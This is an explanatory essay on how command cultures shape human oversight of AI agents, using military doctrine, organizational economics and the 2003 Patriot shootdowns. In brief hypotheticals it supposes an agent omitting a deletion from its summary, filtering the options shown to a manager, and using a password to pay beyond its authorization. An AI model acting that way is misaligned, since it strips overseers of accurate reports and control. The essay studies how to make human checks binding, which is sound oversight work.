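# How Centralized and Decentralized Command Cultures Shape Human Oversight of AI Agents

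## What are detailed command, mission command and a human checkpoint?

Armed forces and companies differ in how much they let subordinates decide. In detailed command, superiors make most decisions themselves and tell subordinates how to carry out a task. In mission command, superiors state the purpose and limits of a task and let subordinates decide how to do it. Officers have argued since the nineteenth century over the merits of each style for commanding human subordinates.

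Organizations now hand work to AI agents, which are AI models with tools that take a series of actions toward a goal. Someone has to work out who may stop an agent, at what point, and whether that person could do so in practice. An organization used to asking permission will probably answer these questions differently from one used to acting first and reporting later. Nobody has tested this directly. The evidence is indirect and comes from military doctrine, accidents with automated weapons, experiments on how people treat a machine's advice, and the record of coding agents at work.

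### Two ways of giving an order

Doctrine is the official written teaching of an armed force. The U.S. Army's current doctrine on mission command, *Mission Command* (2019), describes it as the approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". The reasoning is that war is chaotic, no single person knows enough to make every important decision or could keep up with them all, and the leader on the spot often understands events better than headquarters does.

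The U.S. Army's earlier manual, *Mission Command* (2012), names detailed command and mission command as the two basic concepts of command. The fullest description of detailed command is in the chapter *Command and Control Theory* of the U.S. Marine Corps' 1996 manual. The Marines treat the two styles as competing ways to deal with uncertainty. A commander who uses detailed command tries to reduce uncertainty. Information flows up to the one person with authority to decide, explicit orders flow down, and success depends on strict obedience. This takes time and works badly when communication between the top and bottom breaks down. A commander who uses mission command tries instead to need less certainty. The Marines add that detailed command does not require distrust, but that distrustful organizations tend toward it.

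A real order shows the difference. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant, who was directing the Union armies in the American Civil War, wrote to William Sherman about the spring campaign. Sherman was to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston, push as far as possible into enemy country and damage the resources there. Grant declined to lay down a plan and promised to "leave you free to execute it in your own way". An invented version of the same order, in the detailed style, might run:

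> March south from Chattanooga on 5 May, with the main column along the railway and one division on each road marked on the map. Cover ten miles a day. Halt at the first river, telegraph your position, and do not cross until I reply.

Under the invented order, Sherman stops at the river even if the bridge is undefended, and if the telegraph wire is cut, the whole army stays there. But Grant knows where Sherman is, which matters if another force depends on Sherman waiting. With the real letter, Grant could still check whether Sherman had understood. Grant asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible, and Sherman replied within a week, adding in his own words that he aimed to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against anyone else.

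Grant supplied what is now called commander's intent, a statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, meant to guide subordinates when their orders do not fit the situation. The U.S. Army wants it to be no longer than a brief paragraph and clear enough for soldiers two levels down to remember.

Intent is one of the Army's seven principles of mission command. The others are competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Commanders delegate only as far as their subordinates' competence allows. Trust must be mutual because people who expect blame for an honest mistake will not act on their own. Shared understanding means that superiors and subordinates see the situation and the problem in much the same way. Mission orders state the result to achieve without prescribing the method. Disciplined initiative is the duty to depart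 from an order that no longer fits events, provided the departure serves the intent and the subordinate reports it when able. Risk acceptance means that commanders should reduce the hazards they can and then act, since waiting for perfect intelligence may itself raise the risk.

Everyone is still supervised under mission command. Commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, and they reserve some decisions for themselves. In ordinary cases, though, subordinates should, as far as possible, report what they intend to do and then do it "unless their commander specifically denies them permission". They can treat silence as approval, whereas Sherman, at the river in the invented order, must wait for explicit permission.

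### From Prussia to a range of styles

Mission command began in Prussia. After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers concluded that commanders in the field often knew more about a battle than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, believed that no plan could be certain beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force, and wanted superiors to issue only the most essential orders. The German army wrote the method, Auftragstaktik, into its regulations in 1888. Technology also played a part, and *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* stresses that armies had come to move too fast and spread too far for one person to direct a battle.

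The Germans may not have practised mission command faithfully. Miller's *Mission Command in a Multi-Domain Littoral Environment* cites the historian David Stahel, who argues that in the Second World War the German army mostly centralized its tactics, and that much of the celebrated initiative at higher levels was senior officers doing as they chose. The American manual gives a similar example from May 1940, when German columns had to cross the Ardennes forest on tight timetables and some commanders ignored their assigned routes. General von Kleist blamed the trouble on independent decisions by junior leaders and threatened offenders with death if it grew worse. Once the army reached the river Meuse, it again expected those leaders to show initiative continuously.

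Kleist's army was moving along a range between detailed command and mission command. The Marine Corps calls the two styles theoretical extremes and doubts that any commander relies on one alone. The U.S. Army advises tighter control for an air assault or a river crossing, where many units must coordinate their actions, and looser control for a pursuit. Australian doctrine, as Miller describes it, also puts command on a spectrum, with "prescriptive command" at the centralized end.

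Hill and Niemi (2017) argue in *The Trouble with Mission Command* that decentralization should not be the default. They think decisions should be made by whoever understands the situation best and can still choose in time. Complex problems and high strategic stakes favor centralized control, while poor communications and the need for fast decisions favor delegation. They point out that the Macedonian phalanx would have fallen apart if the men inside it had made independent decisions. This is a fair correction to more romantic accounts of decentralization, but it doesn't settle how to find out, in the middle of events, who understands the situation best.

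### What forces profess and what they practise

A force can also adopt the vocabulary of mission command without changing how it commands. NATO's definition calls for centralized, clear intent with decentralized execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* objects that readers easily take this to mean that only execution is delegated, which is true of every army, including the Russian army, which the paper cites as the modern example of detailed command.

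Even the official doctrines of the American services differ on mission command. When Hill and Niemi wrote, the Army presented it as its whole philosophy of command, while the Navy and the Air Force kept to the joint definition, which treats it as one way of commanding among many. The Air Force has since moved closer to the Army. *Air Force doctrine realigns to create a more lethal, resilient force* announced a new Air Force publication that sets command and control "in the context of mission command". The announcement is evidence of what the Air Force wants, but neither it nor the joint definition shows how much a squadron commander or a ship's captain may decide on an ordinary day.

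General Stephen Townsend, then head of the U.S. Army's training and doctrine command, conceded in the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders blamed years of mandatory training, which had deprived junior leaders of the chance to lead. The 2019 manual was partly an attempt to close this gap between doctrine and practice.

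The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* is harsher. It argues that in the later campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan, huge staffs and detailed orders governed units as small as platoons of a few dozen soldiers, and anything resembling mission command appeared by exception or because communications had failed. The U.S. Army presents the 3rd Infantry Division's 2003 advance on Baghdad as an example of mission command, made possible by clear intent and trust. According to The Strategy Bridge, the division was running 24 hours ahead of what its superior headquarters knew. Both accounts may be true, but the second suggests that headquarters may have granted some of the freedom only because it could not keep up. An opinion piece and a general's candid remark cannot establish how common the gap between doctrine and practice is, but they do show that a manual is weak evidence of behaviour.

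Command culture means the habits of trust, initiative and blame that shape how an organization actually makes decisions, regardless of its doctrine. An organization's procedures may include a rule for overseeing an AI agent, but whether anyone dares to use it depends on the culture.

### Agents and checkpoints

An AI agent takes actions itself, while a chatbot's answer does nothing until a person acts on it. A coding agent asked to repair a faulty program reads the files, changes some of them, runs the tests, and uses the results to choose its next step. It may repeat this hundreds of times. A human checkpoint is a point at which a person may approve, refuse, halt or reverse a machine's action, and there are three places to put one.

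People in the field describe a human as "in the loop" when the machine does not act until the human approves the action. Coding agents do this with permission prompts, in which the agent's software shows the user a request to approve a single action before the agent takes it.

The human can instead be on the loop, which means the machine acts unless the human stops it. This saves a lot of waiting, but it only works if the human can keep up. Hill and Niemi doubt that anyone could keep up with a coordinated group of autonomous weapons. To intervene usefully, a person would have to process information faster than the machines and correct them without breaking their coordination.

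The human can instead review the work afterwards and undo any mistakes, but this works only if the mistakes are reversible. A reviewer can restore an edited file from a saved copy, but cannot recall a missile that has hit its target or a confidential email that a stranger has read.

All three have counterparts in human command. The halt at the river in the invented order is approval in advance. The Army's practice of acting unless the commander objects is a veto, and holding subordinates to account for how they used their authority is review. But the comparison with AI agents is imperfect, so a mission-command organization won't necessarily keep its humans on the loop. An officer earns latitude through training and shared experience, and can lose it, or face a court, for abusing it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* observes that a court can convict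 and punish a fallible commander but not a fallible robot.

When an agent does the work, command style applies at two levels, because a superior directs the human overseer and the overseer directs the agent. Giving the agent more discretion removes checks, but giving the overseer more can strengthen a check. For example, a technician who may halt a system on her own judgement doesn't have to call a supervisor first. Calling an organization decentralized is therefore not very informative unless the reader knows whether the overseer or the agent has the discretion.

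### Why a checkpoint may fail

The person at a checkpoint may show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. This can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice, even with contrary evidence at hand. For example, an operator might accept a label of "hostile" for an aircraft whose course and speed fit an airliner. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not report it. For example, an agent might delete a folder and leave the deletion out of its summary, and a reviewer who reads only the summary might then approve the work.

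Moving the checkpoint changes which error is more likely. Someone who approves proposals one by one mainly risks commission, or agreeing to a bad proposal, while someone who monitors a running system mainly risks omission, or failing to intervene, since there may be no alarm to prompt them. Pressure increases the risk of error. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* cites studies in which operators under high pressure often followed algorithmic recommendations without critical review, and it predicts that junior tactical leaders will do the same as their confidence in the systems grows. This would be a problem for mission command, which relies on those leaders' judgement.

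A checkpoint is binding if a refusal would stop the action and the human has the information, time, skill and standing to refuse. Other checkpoints exist only on paper, so counting the points at which a human may say no is not enough. People can die when a checkpoint is not binding, as they did when US Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The same problem can arise in ordinary office work. For example, a company might require a manager's signature on every change that an agent makes to its payment system. If the manager sees only a one-line summary of each change, has two hundred more waiting, and remembers that the last colleague to refuse one was reprimanded for the delay, the manager signs and the agent's changes go through, even though the company has a rule and a named person in charge.

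## What decides whether a human check can stop an action?

The manager with two hundred changes to sign has the right to refuse every one of them, but the checkpoint isn't binding. To be able to stop an action, the manager also needs power, information, time, skill and the freedom to refuse without penalty.

### The five conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls the power to stop an action "causal power" and contrasts it with "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores whatever the overseer does. A button that halts a whole production line is still a real option, even if nobody wants to press it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system's technical access can exceed its authorization, so the power to stop an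 AI agent depends on software as well as rules. If a company forbids an agent to make payments without a signature, but the agent holds a password that lets it pay anyway, refusing to sign does not stop the payment.

The overseer also needs information. Sterz and colleagues ask only that the person know enough about the risk, and how to reduce it, to do the job. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a more practical test, requiring that the approver be able to inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. It adds that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved how well people and machines perform together. A longer summary from the agent may therefore not help much.

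Too little time undermines both power and information. An overseer with a few seconds to answer a warning may not understand it, and may not reach the button if the option to override lasts only an instant. Long, uneventful stretches are also a problem. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. That person misses the moment to intervene despite having the override button and the necessary knowledge.

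Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because it works through the other conditions. A skilled physician, for example, is more likely to notice that a system's diagnosis is wrong. Competence is still worth listing separately because a new reviewer needs years to gain experience, whereas a company can repair a broken stop button in an afternoon.

Freedom to refuse is the condition that command culture affects most directly. Having to justify decisions may make an overseer more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues note that it may have the opposite effect if overseers must file a report whenever they override the system. An overseer who suspects an error but can't yet explain it may let it through to avoid the report. A rule that requires paperwork only for refusals discourages refusing a little, and a reprimand discourages it much more.

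Strength in one condition doesn't make up for the lack of another. For example, even an expert can't stop an action if the stop button doesn't work. Sterz and colleagues also argue that people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, sufficient knowledge and control over their own conduct. By that standard, a company shouldn't blame its manager for missing a bad change if it gave the manager only a one-line summary that hid the change.

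### Why a superior may follow a subordinate

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Their basic model shows how a manager can keep full formal authority but lose most real authority.

A superior and a subordinate can carry out at most one of several projects, which look identical until somebody investigates. Some are bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. Each can raise that probability by working harder, but extra effort reduces their own payoff. The superior gains B from her favourite project and, on average, αB from the subordinate's favourite, where α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when their interests agree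 more closely.

If the superior has done her homework, she picks her own favourite. If she hasn't, and the subordinate has a proposal, she accepts it, because αB is better than nothing and she has no basis for choosing anything else. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her investigation.

In an invented example, E is 0.1, e is 0.9 and α is 0.8. The superior has formal authority in every case, but she decides from her own knowledge in 10% of them. In 81% she follows the subordinate's proposal, and in the remaining 9% neither of them knows anything and nothing happens.

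She may have good reason not to investigate more. If she is informed she gets B, and if she stays uninformed she gets 0.9 × 0.8 × B, or 0.72B, on average. Becoming informed is therefore worth 0.28B to her. If the subordinate improves, so that e is 1 and α is 0.95, becoming informed is worth only 0.05B, and she will investigate less even if she is neither lazy nor biased. Human review may therefore miss the rare errors of a very good AI agent, because the agent's quality gives the reviewer less reason to investigate.

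The result depends on an assumption that often fails for AI agents. In the basic model, the subordinate's proposal never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing, but an AI agent may propose deleting the only copy of a database. Aghion and Tirole explain in a footnote that if one of the projects would harm the superior, she can use her authority even while uninformed, by refusing until the subordinate produces evidence that rules that project out. She must be able to verify the evidence with little effort. For a coding agent, that evidence would be results from tests run by the reviewer's own system, rather than the agent's assurance that the tests had passed.

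Losing control has a benefit when the subordinate is human, because subordinates in the model investigate more when they expect less interference. This is a fair economic statement of the case for mission command. A subordinate who fears being overruled may also withhold useful information if the superior's interests are far from their own. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to overload its superiors somewhat, because a busy superior can credibly promise not to interfere.

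This benefit probably doesn't carry over to AI agents. It isn't clear that a coding agent works less hard after a reviewer refuses its proposal, but delegation may well affect the human overseer's effort. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) describes a model in which a firm may decline to delegate to an AI that performs better than its employees, because delegation would weaken the employees' incentive to exercise judgement. The paper found only nine pieces of direct evidence on how workplaces divide decisions between people and AI, so this is still mostly theory.

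An agent can also gain real authority by choosing what the human sees. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to systems that list the options and describe their trade-offs. A manager may choose among three options without knowing that the system left out a fourth.

### A reviewer with too many agents

Overload can take away real authority quite suddenly. Imagine a company that sends every agent's requests to one central reviewer, who can handle 120 an hour, or one every 30 seconds. Each agent sends 11 requests an hour. These numbers are invented. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, the average time from request to answer, in hours, is

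1 / (capacity − arrivals).

| Agents | Requests per hour | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 1/21 of an hour, or about 3 minutes |
| 10 | 110 | 1/10 of an hour, or 6 minutes |
| 11 | 121 | No stable average: the queue keeps growing |

Adding a tenth agent increases the work by about a tenth but doubles the delay. An eleventh pushes the arrival rate above capacity, so the formula no longer applies. With twelve agents, 132 requests arrive each hour, and by the end of an eight-hour day about 96 are waiting, which is 48 minutes' work.

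The reviewer can easily shorten the queue by reading faster. Cutting the average review from 30 seconds to about 27.5 would bring the delay with eleven agents back to 6 minutes. Nobody would notice the missing 2.5 seconds, and the company could add a twelfth agent and then a thirteenth in the same way. Waiting times would look normal while the reviewer had less and less time to understand each request. This is a practical worry because people pay less attention to permission prompts as the prompts accumulate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of concern. A company that tracks only how long requests wait will miss this problem. It would also have to put some known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewer catches.

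Urgency has a similar effect in Aghion and Tirole's model. When a project will soon lose its value, the superior investigates only briefly before accepting the proposal, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she doesn't investigate at all.

### Latitude for people and latitude for machines

An organization chooses the overseer's discretion and the agent's separately, so it can combine them in four ways. The table shows all four for an invented shop where an agent pays refunds and a clerk oversees it.

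| | The agent must ask before paying | The agent may pay without asking |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk must refer doubts to a manager | Doubtful refunds wait for the manager. | Money keeps going out while the clerk looks for the manager. |
| The clerk may decide alone | The clerk refuses a doubtful refund on the spot. | The clerk can halt the agent at once, but has to notice the problem first. |

The top right combination is the most dangerous, and a strict organization can create it unintentionally. The U.S. Army's Patriot air defence system came close. A higher headquarters kept tight control over operators by holding engagement authority, the right to order or permit a weapon to fire, but in automatic mode the system would fire unless an operator halted it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked with the system for decades, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that this mode gave operators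 few "decision leverage points" at which to influence an engagement.

In the bottom right combination, the clerk is like a superior who lets a subordinate start work without permission but can still stop it. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. Reversing a project is costly, so the superior steps in only when letting it continue would cost more. Small errors therefore go uncorrected, which may be acceptable for refunds.

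Somebody also has to decide which column an agent belongs in. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that agents shift the gap between formal authority and actual control to whoever designs and configures them. A company can urge its engineers to use their own judgement while a small central team decides what every agent may do without approval. Some of those permissions may have been set before anyone used the system. *Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributed 70 to 90% of safety-related decisions to the earliest design stage.

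### Perrow's dilemma

How much latitude people should have depends partly on the system they are overseeing. The sociologist Charles Perrow classified systems by how tightly coupled and how complex they are. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly affects the next, the order is fixed and there is little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

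Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains why this creates a dilemma about command. In a tightly coupled system, events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system, so control needs to be central. Complex systems need local control because only the operators close to the machinery can make sense of several small failures that interact. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both kinds of control at once, which Perrow thinks is difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organization to supply. He also found that managers of risky systems tended to centralize too much.

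The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 led Perrow to the theory. Four failures occurred together, each of which the operators could easily have handled alone. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators responded as they had been trained to, which made matters worse. Over half the core melted. According to Perrow, all of it would have melted if someone who arrived about two hours in had not seen what the others were missing. Stricter obedience to procedure would not have helped, since the operators were already following it.

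An agent that edits a copy of a program is loosely coupled to everything else, because a reviewer can throw the copy away. Several agents that act on one another's output inside a live payment system are more like Perrow's power plant. A central reviewer may be too far away to understand what the agents are doing, and a local one may not know what else a halt would disrupt. Perrow saw no clear solution short of massive redesign. For software, though, redesign can be fairly cheap. For example, a company can hold each payment for an hour before sending it. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) similarly criticizes Perrow's theory as too pessimistic because it neglects remedies such as loosening the coupling or removing the hazard.

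### The reply from aircraft carriers

Other researchers looked for organizations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, and called them high-reliability organizations. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts spent time aboard U.S. Navy aircraft carriers. A carrier is formally a steep hierarchy, but during flight operations the crew worked as if it were nearly flat, because events on deck moved too fast for appeals up the chain of command. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations on seeing danger. Superiors might criticize the decision later, but they did not punish sailors for being wrong, and they often praised them publicly for being right.

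That sailor has real authority because the halt takes effect at once, and the sailor is close enough to see the problem, has the skill from constant training, and isn't penalized for refusing. Formal rank remains, and Rochlin and colleagues think this stable hierarchy makes the informal cooperation possible because everyone knows where they stand. On their account, an organization can alternate between centralized and decentralized command, which Perrow doubted.

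Dulac and colleagues are not persuaded, arguing that carriers are neither as complex nor as tightly coupled as Perrow's theory requires. In peacetime, when the researchers visited, a carrier could usually delay or divert an aircraft, and safety rarely conflicted with the mission. They also point out that junior sailors can abort a landing but can't order one. Dulac and colleagues warn that individual initiative can cause an accident when many decisions affect one another.

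This seems right as a defence of Perrow, but the one-way rule is useful in itself. An organization can let only its leaders decide to start an action but let anyone nearby stop it. That suits even a fairly strict command culture, provided its leaders can tolerate some unnecessary halts. The rule works only where stopping is safe. If someone halts an agent midway through moving customer records, both the old database and the new one may be left unusable, so the agent's designers need to provide safe places to stop.

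### When two reviewers are worth one

Carriers also rely on many people checking the same thing. As an aircraft comes in to land, the crew must adjust the four engines that control the cables that catch it to suit its weight and speed. A separate team sets each engine by hand, and up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening to the settings. By 1987 the carrier Enterprise had recorded 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, without losing an aircraft to a wrong setting.

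A company might hope for something similar from a second signature. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 20% of an agent's errors, another invented figure. Out of 100 errors, the first catches 20. If the second works independently, he catches 20% of the remaining 80, or 16 more, so together they catch 36%. If he copies the first reviewer's answer, they still catch only 20%.

The result can be even worse if each reviewer relaxes because the other is there. If each then catches only 10%, together they catch 19% even when fully independent, slightly less than one careful reviewer would alone. Aghion and Tirole find a similar problem among several superiors who share the benefit of checking one subordinate. Each is tempted to leave the work to the others, although extra superiors can still improve supervision when checking much more would take any one of them a great deal of effort.

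Checks can also lose their independence by accident. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner whose three engines were backups for one another, but all three lost oil pressure because mechanics had left the same seals out of each. Two conscientious reviewers can likewise make the same mistake if they read the same misleading summary from an agent. A junior reviewer who doesn't dare to disagree with a senior one isn't an independent check either, and this is a particular risk where people expect blame for contradicting a superior. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting overseers form their own view of a case before they see the system's answer. A company could also have the second reviewer form a view before seeing the first reviewer's answer.

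## What did the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show about who was in control?

American Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a U.S. Army battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing its crew of two. Commanders then added a human check to prevent a repeat of the mistake. On 2 April, an officer using that check triggered the launch of a Patriot missile that destroyed a U.S. Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

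### Two modes and a chain of command

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station, a van where the operators sit. The computer keeps a record, called a track, of each object the radar detects, and classifies the object as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other threat. In semi-automatic mode the operator is in the loop, meaning that the battery fires only if the operator tells it to. In automatic mode the operator is on the loop, and the battery fires unless somebody stops it. In either mode the operator can abort the missile in flight.

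Hawley, who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic of its automatic mode derived from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in that decade. Once a human gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer ran the battle. That was reasonable for a nuclear war at the edge of space, but Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and the computer is much more likely to misidentify what it detects. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

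During the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Intercepting one involved too many steps in too little time for a person to take part in each, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was delighted with the results. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning of trouble if the Army kept relying on automatic mode. Nobody acted on the warning, and the Army went on to staff Patriot with less experienced crews and to train them less.

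Each Patriot battery answered to a battalion headquarters, which coordinated several batteries. Above the battalion, an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence in 2003, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's batteries. Patriot's task in the invasion was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews could, however, fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signals. The computer's label for a target therefore helped to settle which human had authority over the decision to fire. The crew could shoot at once if the label was "anti-radiation missile", but were not supposed to shoot on their own initiative if it was "aircraft".

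### The Tornado, 23 March

The main public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes a British Board of Inquiry. At 2:48 a.m. local time, the Tornado, the second of a pair returning from Iraq, had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their screen showing an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The computer identified such missiles partly by their flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover types from around the world, and the descending Tornado met those criteria.

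The battery then challenged the track using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ground station sends a coded signal and equipment aboard a friendly aircraft replies. The battery received no reply, and the crew fired. The missile struck the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing both men instantly.

The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit display didn't show. The Patriot battery could send the encrypted challenge but lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they may have been less useful as a backup than they seem, since a power failure aboard the aircraft could have prevented it from answering either challenge.

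Accounts differ on which mode the battery was in. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's adoption of automatic mode. The British summary names neither mode, but it describes a crew who had about a minute "to decide whether to engage" and then launched the missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command also concluded that the crew fired. This language fits semi-automatic mode best, and the most reasonable reading is that the crew decided to fire. It isn't proof, because an official might also write "the crew launched" if operators had let an automatic engagement go ahead.

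The word "autonomous" causes some of the confusion about who was in control. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which sounds like automatic firing, but the inquiry used the word to mean that the battery was working without direct links to its battalion headquarters. Whether a battery has those links doesn't determine whether a person or its computer decides to fire.

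The sources also disagree about how much time the crew had. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, puts it at less than 10 seconds. That figure and the British inquiry's may count from different moments, but neither source explains its starting point. The British figure deserves more weight for this event because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, whereas Hawley mentions the 10 seconds in passing.

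The crew could have prevented the launch in either mode. The inquiry thought that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed, even if they hadn't identified the aircraft themselves. But their training had concentrated on recognizing generic threats, with little on false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their own radar.

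The battalion headquarters had little chance to overrule the Patriot crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) judged that this relay was probably too slow for the battalion to find out that the threat was false.

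Earlier, the battalion had more influence. It let the battery operate with only one working means of identifying friendly aircraft. According to McCarthy, it also failed to tell the crew to narrow the missile criteria to the weapons Iraq had, which the crew could have done by typing in new values. McCarthy worked from published summaries and couldn't establish what the battalion had considered. The battalion may have judged that troops without missile defence were in more danger than friendly aircraft.

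Others had missed chances to prevent the shootdown before the Tornado appeared on the Patriot crew's screen. The approach procedures for Ali Al Salem didn't allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The ground crew had tested only the encrypted IFF mode before take-off. The airmen had a procedure for flying with failed IFF, but to use it they had to know that the IFF had failed. In the final minute, only the Patriot crew could have refused to fire, and they had less information than almost anyone above them in the chain of command.

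### The second look, 2 April

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a chance to look again before a battery fired, so they ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode and keep processing targets, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status. In principle this was a strong check, because the default was not to fire and a human had to act deliberately to change that.

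In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. *Machine Failing* explains that when several Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create the path of a missile that didn't exist. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement at battalion level, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher became ready.

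The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by colliding with it. The seeker was searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist, and it detected the F-18 instead.

The director had the right to refuse and could have done so by leaving the launchers on standby, but did not accurately understand what the order to make them ready would do. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. In semi-automatic mode, a human still had a decision to make after the "ready" order, but in automatic mode, with standby serving as the check, that order was the last human decision.

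Office software can easily have the same problem. Suppose a company blocks an agent's payments by cutting off its access to the bank, but leaves the payment task running. A manager who restores access just to check the balance also releases the payments.

The battery crews could in principle have halted the engagement or aborted the missile after launch. Hawley doesn't report whether any of them hesitated. They had just received an instruction from the headquarters that was supposed to provide the second check, so they had reason to assume it had done so. This resembles the problem of two reviewers who are each less careful because the other is there.

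An Army board of inquiry later recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement. It held that the evidence available at the time, after the launch, was sufficient to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight and considers the reprimand unwarranted, since the crews did what their training and their commanders' attitudes had taught them. Hawley also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain it had engaged the F-18. The board's case is stronger than Hawley allows in one respect, because the ability to abort a missile is pointless if nobody is expected to use it. Still, punishing the director does not remove the double meaning of "ready", so the next officer could make the same mistake.

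### Taking away permission to fire

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically approved the shot. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

This put the decision to fire with people who could see more of the sky. A battery could no longer fire just because a target was labeled an anti-radiation missile, as the crew that shot down the Tornado had done. Hawley objects that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for a battery to request permission and get an answer, so the change in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Its effect on missile defense was never tested, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to intercept and Patriot didn't launch again during the campaign.

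This kind of check can stop a bad shot and still work poorly. If the Air Force can't answer in time, its silence has the same effect as a refusal, and the officer who holds the authority isn't really choosing between yes and no. Anyone on an aircraft carrier's deck may halt operations because a halt is usually safe, but for a battery protecting troops from a ballistic missile, a halt may be the most dangerous choice available.

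How often each kind of error occurs depends on what is in the sky. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Never firing was an unattractive policy because of those nine engagements.

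Two of the eleven engagements by American Patriot units destroyed friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18%. That rate led Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, to ask Hawley's laboratory for help. *Machine Failing* puts the rate at 25% by counting a third incident, in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the F-16's pilot destroyed the battery. Patriot didn't fire in that case, so 18% is the better measure of its mistaken shots.

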